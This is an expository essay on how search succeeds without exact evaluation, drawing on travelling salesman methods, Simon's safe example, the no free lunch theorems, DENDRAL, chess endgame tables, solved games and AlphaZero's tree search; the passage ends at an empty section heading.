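# Searching for ideas without exact evaluation: heuristics and world models in scientific discovery

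## Search spaces, evaluation and heuristics

Much of science and engineering is a kind of search. A chemist looks for a molecule that will bind to a protein, and a mathematician looks for a proof. The search space is the set of all candidates that a search could in principle consider, and it grows exponentially with the length of the candidates. If a proof takes ten steps and each step has a hundred possible moves, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and an eleventh step multiplies that number by a hundred.

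Evaluation adds to the difficulty of searching a large space. An evaluator is any procedure that scores a candidate or a partial step towards one. The evaluation is exact when calculation or proof guarantees the score, but for most theories, drugs and plans we have only estimates. How is discovery possible when there are too many ideas to search exhaustively and most of them can't be scored exactly?

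People do make discoveries, so the difficulty can be overcome. The usual explanation is that they rely on heuristics and world models. A heuristic is a fallible rule or learned estimate for choosing which step or candidate to try next. A world model is a representation of how some part of the world works, which can be used to predict the consequences of untried actions or hypotheses. A problem in which mathematicians can measure success to the second is a useful starting point for asking what each contributes where scores are uncertain.

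### A salesman and twenty cities

A travelling salesman has a list of cities and the distances between them, and wants the shortest round trip that visits each city once. With 20 cities he can fix the starting point, put the other 19 in any order, and halve the count because a tour has the same length in both directions. That leaves 19!/2 tours, about 6 × 10^16. Brute-force search means trying every candidate, or candidates at random, with no guide to which are promising. At a billion tours a second it would take nearly two years here. For 33 cities the mathematician William Cook, in *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*, imagined handing the job to the fastest supercomputer of 2009, at one operation per tour, and arrived at roughly 28 trillion years. (Dividing 32!/2 tours by the machine's speed gives nearer 3 trillion, which is no help to the salesman.)

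Can anyone evaluate tours exactly? It depends on what needs evaluating. A finished tour is easy: add up 20 distances.

A partial tour is harder to evaluate than a complete one. Suppose the salesman has chosen his first five stops and wants to know whether he has made a good start. The exact value of a start is the length of the best tour that begins that way, and finding it means solving the same sort of problem over the remaining cities. A fast and exact way to find this value would also solve the full problem, because the salesman could evaluate every possible next stop at each city and take the best. For 20 cities, this would take 190 evaluations.

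The claim that no shorter tour exists is about all 6 × 10^16 tours, so a salesman who has the shortest tour cannot tell from that tour alone that it is the shortest.

### Finding short tours

The obvious heuristic is the greedy one, which always goes to the nearest unvisited city. *Finding Tours* describes how the mathematician Merrill Flood used it in 1956 on a 49-city problem, starting from Washington, D.C. He first adjusted the travel costs, and afterwards improved the resulting tour locally. Greedy tours need such improvement because they skip awkward cities while closer ones remain, then have to make long trips back to them at the end. Even the best rules for building a tour from scratch typically produce one about 10 to 15 per cent longer than the optimum.

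Local improvement starts from a complete tour and makes small changes to it. The simplest version removes two links and reconnects the pieces the other way round, keeping the change if the tour gets shorter. A version called 3-Opt, which exchanges three links at a time, typically gets within 3 or 4 per cent of the optimal length. Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan, at Bell Laboratories, let the number of exchanged links vary. Their method removes a link, adds a shorter one at the loose end, removes another to make room, and continues as long as the total saving stays positive. It typically gets within 1 or 2 per cent. In the early 1970s, it found the optimum for every problem Lin and Kernighan tried, the largest of which had 110 cities. About three minutes of computing on a 100-city problem gave them the optimum with more than 95 per cent confidence, although the method does not prove that a tour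 is optimal.

These methods rely on the easy sort of evaluation, in which the searcher compares finished tours, each a small change from the last, and never learns the true value of a partial tour. This can be enough to find the shortest tour. On 10 December 2024 Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University, whose program LKH descends from Lin and Kernighan's method, received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, he had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour. The next day, by merging 47 tours, he found one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days of walking. The first tour was 0.09 per cent longer than the second, which was the shortest possible, although nobody could have known that in December.

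### Proving that no tour is shorter

There are roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes possible tours of the Korean bars. To prove that one tour is the shortest, we need to find a minimum length for all tours without examining them individually, and show that this tour matches it.

A small example shows how a tour can be proved optimal without checking the others. Six cities lie in two clusters of three, with a distance of 1 between cities in the same cluster and 10 between cities in different clusters. There are 60 possible tours. Each has six links, and at least two of them must cross between the clusters, because the tour has to return to where it started. The other four links have length at least 1, so no tour can be shorter than 24. A tour that visits all of one cluster and then all of the other has length 24, so it is optimal.

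Cook and his colleagues do the same on a large scale. They give each link a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the tour uses it, and allow fractions. They impose the two rules of the small example: the values of the links at each stop must sum to two, and those of the links leaving any group of stops must sum to at least two. Linear programming then finds the values that give the shortest total length. Every real tour obeys these rules, so none can be shorter than this total, which is therefore a lower bound. If the solution contains fractions, they look for another rule that all tours obey and this solution breaks, add it, and solve again. The bound gradually rises. When it stalls, they pick a link and split the problem into tours that use it and tours that do not. They discard any branch whose lower bound is no shorter than the best tour known, which can rule out an enormous number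 of tours without listing them.

For the Korean bars this took about three months and, very roughly, 44 years of processor time, spread over many machines. It needed only 2,121 subproblems, where the team's 2018 proof for 49,687 British pubs had needed 557,271. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* calls the result the largest road-map instance solved to provable optimality. (By number of points the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*, a tour of 109,399 stars measured in straight lines, is larger, but that is an easier kind of map.)

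A route-planning program estimated the walking times, and actual times will differ a little. Statisticians would call the table a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that is imperfectly correlated with the one that matters and is used in its place. The proof applies only to the times in the table. The difference hardly matters for bars, but in other fields, such as drug discovery, the gap between proxy and goal is most of the difficulty.

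The methods used on the Korean tour do not always produce a provably optimal answer. For 250,000 stars, the University of Waterloo's *250,000 Stars* reports a tour of 979,419.1 parsecs and a lower bound of 979,414.9, and the same methods failed to close the gap of 4.2 parsecs. Nobody has proved an optimum for a tour of all the world's registered towns either. The University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* records that Yuichi Nagata shortened the best known tour, of about 7.5 million kilometres, by 44 metres in October 2025. The best lower bound shows that the previous record was at most 0.0471 per cent above the optimum. Both results are excellent by practical standards. But Cook's team also asked whether their changes of method had simply been lucky on the Korean data. Each trial took 44 processor-years, so they could not run enough to find out.

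Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all instances would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. If they are right, no fast method can guarantee a tour at most c times as long as the best for arbitrary distances, however large c is. To see why, suppose such a method existed. Take n towns with roads between some of them, and ask whether a round trip can use only those roads and visit each town once. This question is also NP-hard. Now give every existing road length 1 and every missing road a length greater than c × n. If the round trip exists, the best tour has length n, so the method must return a tour no longer than c × n, which cannot include a missing road. If the round trip does not exist,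 every tour includes a missing road. Checking the returned tour for missing roads would therefore answer the NP-hard question quickly.

This argument does not apply to real maps, because a detour through a third town is never shorter than the direct route. Heuristics for the travelling salesman problem succeed because of this regularity in distances. A problem without such a regularity may have no structure for heuristics to exploit, even if it belongs to the same formal class.

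### Feedback along the way

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why some huge spaces are easy to search. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he asks how long it takes to open a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind searcher will on average try half of the 100^10 combinations, or fifty billion billion. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the searcher can work on one dial at a time, needs about 50 tries for each, and opens the safe after about 500.

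The search space is still the same size, but the click gives an exact evaluation of a partial step, which the travelling salesman doesn't have. The door opening evaluates only a finished candidate.

More generally, suppose a searcher must get d steps in a row right, and gets each one right with probability q. If he learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was right, each attempt succeeds with probability q^d, so he needs about 1/q^d attempts. If he learns after each step, he needs about 1/q tries per step, or d/q in all.

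| Steps (d) | Chance of a right step (q) | Whole attempts, feedback only at the end | Single tries, feedback at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 10^20 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 50% | 1,024 | 20 |
| 100 | 50% | about 10^30 | 200 |
| 100 | 95% | about 170 | about 105 |

(For the safe the formula gives 1,000 tries and Simon gives 500, because his searcher remembers which settings have failed and does not repeat them.)

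Step-by-step feedback reduces the number of attempts from an exponential in the number of steps to the product of the steps and the options at each step, as Simon's safe suggests. The last two rows show that good guesses can also greatly reduce the number of attempts. A guide that is right half the time is useful over ten steps but not over a hundred. One that is right 95 per cent of the time gets through a hundred steps in about 170 attempts, with no feedback until the end. A guide can therefore be useful without being certain, but it has to be right more often on a longer path, where small gains in accuracy save many attempts.

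The search can still work when the clicks are unreliable. If there is a 5 per cent chance on each dial that the searcher hears a click at the wrong setting and moves on, he gets all ten dials right about 60 per cent of the time. When the door stays shut, he starts again. On average he opens the safe in fewer than two rounds, after about 840 tries, which is still far fewer than 10^20. This works because the door gives an exact test at the end, and because his mistakes vary from round to round. Without the door, he would never find out that he had made a mistake. If one dial always clicked at the same wrong setting, he would repeat the same error in every round.

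Simon warned that his safe example may exaggerate the saving, since it assumes that all combinations are equally likely at the start. His other example, a more modest one, has two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. One builds each watch as a single piece, which falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred at each part, the first man takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Both men always put the parts together in the right order, without guessing, so the whole advantage comes from keeping partial results. Simon thought that in problem solving, a recognisable bit of progress plays the role of the stable unit.

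He attributed the rest of the advantage to heuristics, which he described as rules of thumb about which paths to try first and which leads are promising. He traced their power to information from outside the searcher, who either has tried some paths and seen the results or remembers what worked on a similar problem. Remembering helps only if the new problem resembles the old one, and a theorem describes what happens when that resemblance isn't guaranteed.

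### Why success depends on structure

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered all possible problems at once. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores. A problem, for them, is any assignment of scores to candidates, however arbitrary. A search algorithm is a rule that looks at the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and picks a new one. They proved that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

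Σ P(s | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(s | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all problems f, and P is the probability of seeing the particular sequence of scores s in the first m tries. Any measure of success based on those scores therefore has the same average for every algorithm. A method that always moves towards better scores does no better, over all problems, than one that always moves towards worse ones, or than picking at random.

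A small example shows why. Suppose there are three candidates in a row, each with a score of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. The searcher tries the first candidate and sees a 1. Four problems remain. The second candidate scores 1 in exactly two of them, and so does the third, so the searcher has learned nothing about either.

Now suppose the searcher knows that scores never fall from left to right. Only four of the eight problems fit: 000, 001, 011 and 111. He should try the third candidate first, since it scores 1 in three of the four, while the first candidate does so in only one. But if scores never rise from left to right, the same choice is the worst he could make. As Wolpert and Macready stress, the searcher has to know what structure a problem has and choose the algorithm to suit it. They attribute the success of travelling salesman methods to years of research that have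 aligned the algorithms with the kinds of instance that interest researchers. Their theorem does not cover the splitting and discarding that proved the Korean tour optimal, because that method scores partial solutions, and the theorem applies only to methods that score complete candidates alone.

An average over all possible problems may matter little to scientists, because almost all of those problems are patternless tables of scores that no formula could summarise, and scientists rarely work on them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces the uniform average with one that gives more weight to problems with short descriptions, and proves that some algorithms then do better on average than others. That result is about learning to classify examples, so it applies to search only by analogy. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes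 a related empirical claim, that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks are biased towards that structure.

Wolpert and Macready had a partial answer to this. If one also averages over all the ways in which problems might be structured, again no algorithm comes out ahead. That is correct, but it leaves open how problems in our world are structured. If simple regularities are common in our world, then a bias towards simplicity is very general knowledge about it, and a searcher can use that knowledge in many fields without studying each from scratch. A theorem can't settle whether they are common. The theorem does rule out a guide that works well whatever the world is like, which raises the question of what knowledge a successful search program contains, and where that knowledge is located.

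### DENDRAL: a heuristic and a world model at work

Around 1970, a group at Stanford had a program called Heuristic DENDRAL for working out the structure of unknown molecules. The main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks up molecules with an electron beam and records the amount of fragments at each mass. The search space consisted of isomers, the different ways of joining the same atoms. Nobody had an exact evaluator because chemists only partly understood how molecules fragment.

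Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, describe the basic design as generate and test. A Structure Generator could list every possible structure for a given formula, without repeats. It contained no theory of mass spectrometry, which was left to the Predictor. The Predictor took a candidate structure, worked out the spectrum it should give, and compared this with the measured spectrum. It was a world model in the full sense of the term, because it gave the expected result of an experiment on a molecule that might never have existed.

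The pair did fairly well on amino acids, helped by a crude rule for pruning half-built structures. For example, a cluster of two carbon, three hydrogen and two oxygen atoms weighs 59 units, so if the spectrum had no peak at 59, the program dropped every structure containing that cluster. For threonine, this rule and some rules about chemical stability cut 1,758 possible structures to 2, and the Predictor ranked the right one first. For leucine, about 10,000 structures came down to 288. The Predictor eliminated 277 of those, but the right answer only tied for second.

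A good world model is not automatically good at evaluating partial solutions. When larger molecules overwhelmed the program, the group tried calling the Predictor on every partial structure. This failed partly because the Predictor was too slow to run so often. Its theory was also strongest on how molecules break near their ends, while the generator built them from the middle outwards, so the Predictor was least useful when the generator had to make a decision.

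The approach that worked used a Planner, which read the spectrum before the search began and restricted the generator to structures that fitted it. The Planner's rules were heuristics, many of them taken from chemists' working habits. One rule identified ketones, molecules in which a carbon–oxygen group of mass 28 joins two chains. A ketone tends to break on either side of that group, and in both cases the fragment keeps the group. The masses of the two possible fragments therefore add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, so the program looked for two peaks with that sum. A rule like this excludes a whole region of the search space at once. The LessWrong essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes everyday planning similarly. Someone with a crowded calendar who is planning a trip to the shops checks the calendar first,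 because it excludes the most options, and then chooses a shop, rather than inventing complete itineraries and rejecting them one by one.

The published counts show what the Planner could do. Those in the last column also use data from a second instrument, a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer. The program got the number of methyl groups (CH₃) in the molecule from these data.

| Compound | Possible structures | Left after mass spectrum | Left after NMR as well |
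|---|---|---|---|
| 3,7-dimethyl-1-octanol | 989 | 211 | 41 |
| Tri-n-hexylamine | 2,156,010 | 240 | 1 |
| Di-n-decyl ether | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

The figures for tri-n-hexylamine come from Buchs, Delfino and colleagues, in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, and the others come from Feigenbaum and colleagues. In the last row, the mass spectrum alone left well over a million candidates, and a count of methyl groups removed all but one. Every branch in a carbon chain ends in a methyl group, so a low count excludes all the branched structures, which are the great majority. This second, independent kind of evidence helped more than any cleverer analysis of the spectrum would have. Feigenbaum and colleagues remark that human experts with only the mass spectrum did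 no better.

Narrowing the list to one candidate does not prove that the candidate is correct, because the rules may have excluded the right structure. Buchs and colleagues report that the program kept the correct structure for all 91 of their amine spectra, but they also mention adding a rule to handle troublesome cases among their own examples, so the 91 spectra are not an independent test. In earlier work on ketones, the program had excluded the right answer for two compounds, and the group then revised its rules. They could do so because they already knew what those compounds were, whereas with an unknown compound the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

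For amines, the Planner became so effective that the program no longer used the Predictor. The group described the relevant theory as having moved from "first principles" in the Predictor to "cookbook recipes" in the Planner. A typical amine problem then took about half a second, and the group estimated that the specialised rules could be as much as thirty thousand times faster than the general method. But the amine rules were useless for other molecules, so each new family needed its own, and working them out by hand was slow. Once a chemist had decided which part of the theory of fragmentation to use, the rules followed from it, so Feigenbaum and his colleagues concluded that a program should derive them.

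## Chess endgame tables: exact answers by checking every position

DENDRAL's Predictor was only as accurate as the chemists' theory of how molecules break. In chess, the rules determine exactly what every legal move leads to, so a program that contains them has a perfect world model. If few enough pieces are left on the board, the program can go through every position and work out whether the player to move wins, loses or draws. The result is an endgame table, which lists every position with a given set of pieces, along with its exact value and usually the number of moves to the end. A player with such a table has an exact evaluation of every partial step, which the travelling salesman lacked.

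### Working backwards from checkmate

In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman proposed building these tables by retrograde analysis, which starts at the end of the game. A program lists every arrangement of the pieces twice, once with each player to move, and then marks positions in rounds:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for the opponent.
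3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position already marked as won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing. Whatever is still unmarked is a draw.

King and queen against king is a small example. After merging mirror images and rotations, there are ten squares for the lone king, at most 60 for the other king and 62 for the queen, so there are at most 37,200 arrangements. We can work backwards from two of the checkmates. With White's king on c6, a Black king on b8 is in checkmate if the queen is on b7, and a Black king on d8 is in checkmate if the queen is on d7. If the queen is on h7 instead and it is White's move, the queen can move along the row to give mate in either case, so step 2 marks both positions as won.

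In the next position, the Black king is on c8 and it is Black's turn. The king can move only to b8 or d8, and White wins in both cases, so step 3 marks this position as lost. In the position before that, White's king is on d5 and it is White's turn. Moving the king to c6 reaches the lost position, so White wins in two moves. When the rounds are finished, almost every position is a win for White, and no win takes more than ten moves. The exceptions include positions where Black can take an undefended queen. That leaves only the two kings, which is a draw, so step 3 never marks these positions as lost.

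Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program has to build the tables for all the smaller endings before starting on a larger one, and tables for endings without pawns before those with pawns.

### How far the tables go

| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Multiple of the row above | Storage in the Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | – | 26 kilobytes |
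| 4 | 125 million | 340 | 4.3 megabytes |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 207 | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 146 | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 112 | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 90 | about 2 petabytes (estimate) |

Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece Syzygy tables in five months in 2018, using two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory, according to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the free chess site Lichess. Lichess' *Op1* presents a partial set of eight-piece tables, computed by the physicist Marc Bourzutschky, and describes the full set as "not on the horizon".

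Bourzutschky's set covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote before a capture, and any capture leaves seven pieces, for which tables already exist. If another pawn promotes, the facing pair remains, so play never leads to an eight-piece position outside the set. Bourzutschky could therefore compute this set without the other eight-piece positions. It makes up 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. The files came to 63 tebibytes. Neither Bourzutschky in the United States nor his collaborator Niklas Fiekas in Europe had fibre internet at home, so the files crossed the Atlantic on three hard drives.

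A full game starts with 32 pieces, and chess has an estimated 10^44 or so legal positions, which nobody expects to list. Even exhaustive checking depends on finding small sets of positions that can be solved separately from the rest.

Within its range, a table can find wins that no player or ordinary program would see. A six-piece position that Lewis Stiller reported in 1991 takes 262 moves to mate, and ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) notes that in most cases the slightest inaccuracy on the way leads to an immediate draw. The seven-piece record is 549 moves counting to mate, or 517 counting to mate or a winning capture or promotion. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that the longest eight-piece win Bourzutschky had found was 584 moves by the second count, after working through only some of the eight-piece endings.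 Many people had expected more than a thousand. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position that Black wins by force, where a chess engine running at full speed estimates that Black is only slightly better.

### What players learned from the tables

A queen beats a rook from almost any normal position, in at most 35 moves with best play. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against Belle, a chess computer from Bell Laboratories that defended with the help of a table. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Browne failed to win in time and, according to DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*, conceded the draw after 45 moves. He came better prepared to a rematch and, according to Rubery in *Mark Rubery Chess*, won the rook on move 50.

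The last 16 moves of that win repeat one idea, which DavidMMIX recommends to anyone who has to play this ending. Browne kept reaching positions where Black would have been safe if he could pass, but every legal move made his position worse (chess players call this zugzwang). Browne took more moves than the shortest win in the table, but he found a method that a person could remember.

The ending of two bishops against a knight was a harder test because the books were wrong about it. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz judged that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a certain defensive set-up near a corner, and every later authority agreed. Ken Thompson, Belle's programmer, asked which five-piece ending to examine, and John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine EG, suggested this one. *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), published in EG, reports that the bishops always win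 apart from exceptional short draws, though the win can take 66 moves.

Roycroft studied ten of the computer's winning lines, with all the equally fast alternatives marked, and divided the play into five phases. White first frees a bishop from the corner, and Black then heads for the old defensive set-up. White forces Black out of it with a manoeuvre similar to one Roycroft had published in 1972. The fourth phase consists of about 23 moves "not to be found in any book", which he described as sometimes excruciatingly slow and mysterious. In the final dozen or so moves, Black loses the knight. Roycroft could therefore explain White's aims for about two thirds of the win but could only report the moves for the rest.

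He added that researchers in artificial intelligence hoped to derive "expert systems" from such tables, programs that would play equally well without looking anything up. DENDRAL's designers had similarly wanted a program to derive their Planner's rules. For human readers, the grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on the tables. Rubery borrows one of Nunn's terms for queen against rook, the "third-rank defence". Such a name helps a player recognise a whole group of positions and remember what to do in them.

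Before endgame tables existed, the Russian chess composer Alexei Troitsky worked out by hand much of the ending of two knights against a pawn, in which the win can take 115 moves. André Chéron extended his analysis. According to ChessBase, the tables confirmed much of what the two men had found.

### Brute facts and short rules

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that any human understanding of a fifty-move mate from an endgame table is largely an illusion. In his view, the moves are best because of the entire tree of possibilities beneath them, and no small, self-contained explanation exists. Asking for one is like asking why the billionth digit of pi is what it is. One reply is that we may just lack a good teacher, since the programs that build the tables don't explain them. A better author of chess textbooks, human or machine, might find an elegant way of looking at these endings.

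We could test this by looking for a short rule that reproduces the table. In a simpler game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Retrograde analysis marks 0 stones as lost for the player to move, 1, 2 and 3 as won, 4 as lost, and so on. A table for heaps of up to a million stones has about a million entries, but they all follow from the rule that the player to move loses exactly when the number of stones is a multiple of four. Somebody who had seen only the table might have thought its entries had no simpler explanation.

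A player needs a rule that is short enough to learn and quick enough to use at the board. The rules of chess and the four steps of retrograde analysis fit on a few pages and together reproduce every endgame table exactly, but the computation is far too long to do during a game. A computer could apply a proposed rule to every position in the table and count the mistakes, which is a far better test than we can give most explanations.

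The rule only has to keep the win and make progress, as Browne did, even if a faster win exists. Table play is strange partly because it always follows the quickest mate, when a slower route might be easier to explain. Allowing slower wins won't help much in Stiller's position, where most inaccuracies immediately turn the win into a draw.

The storage figures give a little evidence of how regular endgame results are. The seven-piece tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position, while a random list of wins, draws and losses in equal numbers would need about 1.6 bits per position. Some of the saving is trivial, because in many endings one result is much more common than the others. The compressed tables are also still far too large to count as a rule.

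Gwern may well be right about some endings and wrong about others. Roycroft's five phases suggest he could even be right about one part of a win and wrong about another. Finding a good rule for an ending would prove him wrong about that ending. Proving him right is much harder, because it would require ruling out every rule a person could learn, including those nobody has thought of.

### Checking a table without understanding it

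A program can check that a table is correct without settling that argument, by comparing each entry with the entries one move away. Each player's moves are counted separately, and checkmate is a loss in 0. A win in n must have a move that leaves the opponent with a loss in n − 1, and no move that leaves a quicker loss. Any other loss in n must have only moves that leave the opponent with a win, the slowest of which is a win in n − 1. A draw must have no move that leaves the opponent with a loss and, unless the player has no legal move, at least one move to another draw.

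If every entry passes the check, the whole table is right. The program can recognise checkmates from the rules, wins in 1 depend only on checkmates, losses in 2 depend only on wins in 1, and so on. From a drawn position, each player can always move to another draw, so neither can force a win.

This argument depends on the distances. Without them, a faulty table could mark a group of drawn positions as won for White, with each "winning" move leading only to another position in the group. Every entry would agree with its neighbours, yet White could play on forever without winning. The distances rule this out because they have to fall with each move. They serve as a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer to make it quick to check.

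A person can check any single entry against its neighbours in a few minutes, but only a machine can check 424 trillion of them, so we have to trust the checking program and the hardware. Roycroft warned readers in 1983 not to trust computers blindly in unexplored territory. Bourzutschky confirmed his 584-move record with two independent programs.

### Checkers and Othello: estimates that guide a proof

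Listing every position is impossible for most games, but proving the result with best play doesn't require checking them all. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is considering another. If one of Black's replies guarantees Black at least a draw, the new move can't be an improvement, and White can ignore the other replies. Alpha–beta search uses this reasoning to skip positions. With ten moves in each position, looking 20 moves ahead without it means checking about 10^20 positions. With it, a program that always tries the best move first needs to check only about 10^10.

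The program does not know the best move in advance, so it searches using an estimate. A bad estimate slows the search but does not change the final answer, because the program discards a line only when it has proved that the line cannot matter. DENDRAL's rules were riskier, since a wrong rule could exclude the right molecule.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) used this approach to prove that checkers is a draw. The team worked backwards to build a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached the table. Their checkers program, Chinook, scored the positions in between. The program managing the proof first treated scores above a modest threshold as wins and scores below its negative as losses, and completed a proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold in steps, filling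 in the missing parts of the proof each time, until the threshold reached the score of a real win and the proof no longer relied on any estimate. The forward search visited about 10^14 of the 5 × 10^20 possible positions, or one in five million.

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims that Othello, which has around 10^28 positions, is also a draw with perfect play. He first had a modified version of the program Edax spend ten seconds evaluating each of 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares. From these he chose 2,587 whose estimated results would together prove the draw if they were correct. To check them, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Whenever an exact result contradicted the estimate for one of these later positions, the program substituted the exact value and worked out which further positions it needed to solve. All 2,587 of the original estimates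 were correct. The search visited about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, roughly one in seven billion of those in the game.

Much of that effort went into positions that Edax had already rated as clearly won or lost. There was reason not to skip them, since some took surprisingly long to solve and Takizawa suspects that Edax's estimates are systematically wrong for positions that rarely occur in real games.

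Experts had long expected both games to be draws, so their agreement with the computations is only weak evidence that there were no errors. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency and had some of the computations independently verified. Takizawa, working alone, relied mainly on computers with error-correcting memory and released his code and raw results so that others could repeat the work. I would put more confidence in the checkers proof because some of it was independently verified.

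Unlike an endgame table, neither proof gives a value for every position. A player who follows one of them from the start will never lose, but if the opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes an intermediate standard, in which a solution must cover every position reachable when at least one side has played optimally, so it also shows how to exploit mistakes. For Connect Four, this required thousands of times fewer positions than a full solution. The method can also produce a certificate that others can verify.

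*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) used the chess engine Stockfish, mostly on ordinary laptops, to prove that a version of chess on a five-by-five board is a draw. The proof is short enough for a person to check by hand. Nobody has proved the result for the full board. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next great game to be solved, but that this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Until chess is solved, programs that play it from the opening have to rely on estimated values.

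## AlphaZero and Go programs: playing well on estimated values

In chess, DeepMind's program AlphaZero had exact rules and an exact result for each finished game, but it had to estimate the value of the positions in between. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the same design learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games.

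### How AlphaZero chooses a move

A neural network takes a position and estimates a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess about which moves to examine. It also estimates the position's value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw.

A tree search then decides which continuations deserve attention. On each visit, the search follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds this estimate to the running average of every move along the line. To decide which move to follow, the search favours moves with a high average, a high probability and few visits so far. The usual formula, which AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero also used, picks the move with the largest

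Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gives it, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to the position it is played from. The constant c sets how much the search explores moves with few visits.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1, let Q be 0 for an unvisited move, and count the network's first evaluation of the position as one visit. All values are from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

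| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A | |

The first visit goes to A, the move the network ranks highest, and returns a value slightly worse than a draw. The second goes to B, which looks good at 0.3. The third goes one move deeper below B, where the opponent has a strong reply, so B's average falls to 0.1. The fourth visit goes back to A. As visits accumulate, most of those below B go to the opponent's best replies, and B's average comes to reflect good play by both sides. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

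C's score rises slowly while the search visits other moves, so C will eventually get a visit unless A or B is getting good results. But if the network gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, its bonus is still below 0.03 after 800 visits, and the search may never try it. Skipping such moves keeps the amount of computation manageable, but the search can miss a good move if the network initially gives it far too low a probability.

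### How the results train the network

During training, AlphaZero played both sides and searched for 800 visits before each move. The rules gave the result of the finished game, z, which was −1, 0 or 1. The program then adjusted the network's weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a penalty on large weights. The first term compares the value estimate v with the result. An estimate of 0.3 in a game that ended in a loss adds 1.69 to the total, whereas an estimate of −0.8 would have added only 0.04. The second term, a sum over the legal moves, compares the network's probabilities p with the shares of visits π that the search gave to each move. If B received 600 of the 800 visits, the network's probability for B moves from 0.3 towards 0.75. The next search therefore starts from better guesses, and its visits give the network something better still to imitate.

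The result of one game is weak evidence about any position in it, since a player can reach a winning position and then blunder. But AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, so it had many results for each type of position. It presumably learned to evaluate positions near the end of the game first, because even a search with random estimates can reach checkmate from there. Once the network's estimates for those positions were roughly right, searches from slightly earlier positions could use them. Retrograde analysis follows the same order, but AlphaZero learned estimates rather than exact values, and only for the kinds of positions that came up in its own games.

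The chess training took nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips producing games and another 64 training the network. AlphaZero used the same method for all three games, but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. The no free lunch theorem would lead us to expect something like this, because the knowledge that suits a search to one game has to be stored somewhere, and AlphaZero stores it in the network's weights. AlphaZero works out its own rules for each game, as DENDRAL's designers had hoped a program would for molecules, but its rules are millions of numbers that a person could not read as a recipe.

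### Fewer positions, better estimates

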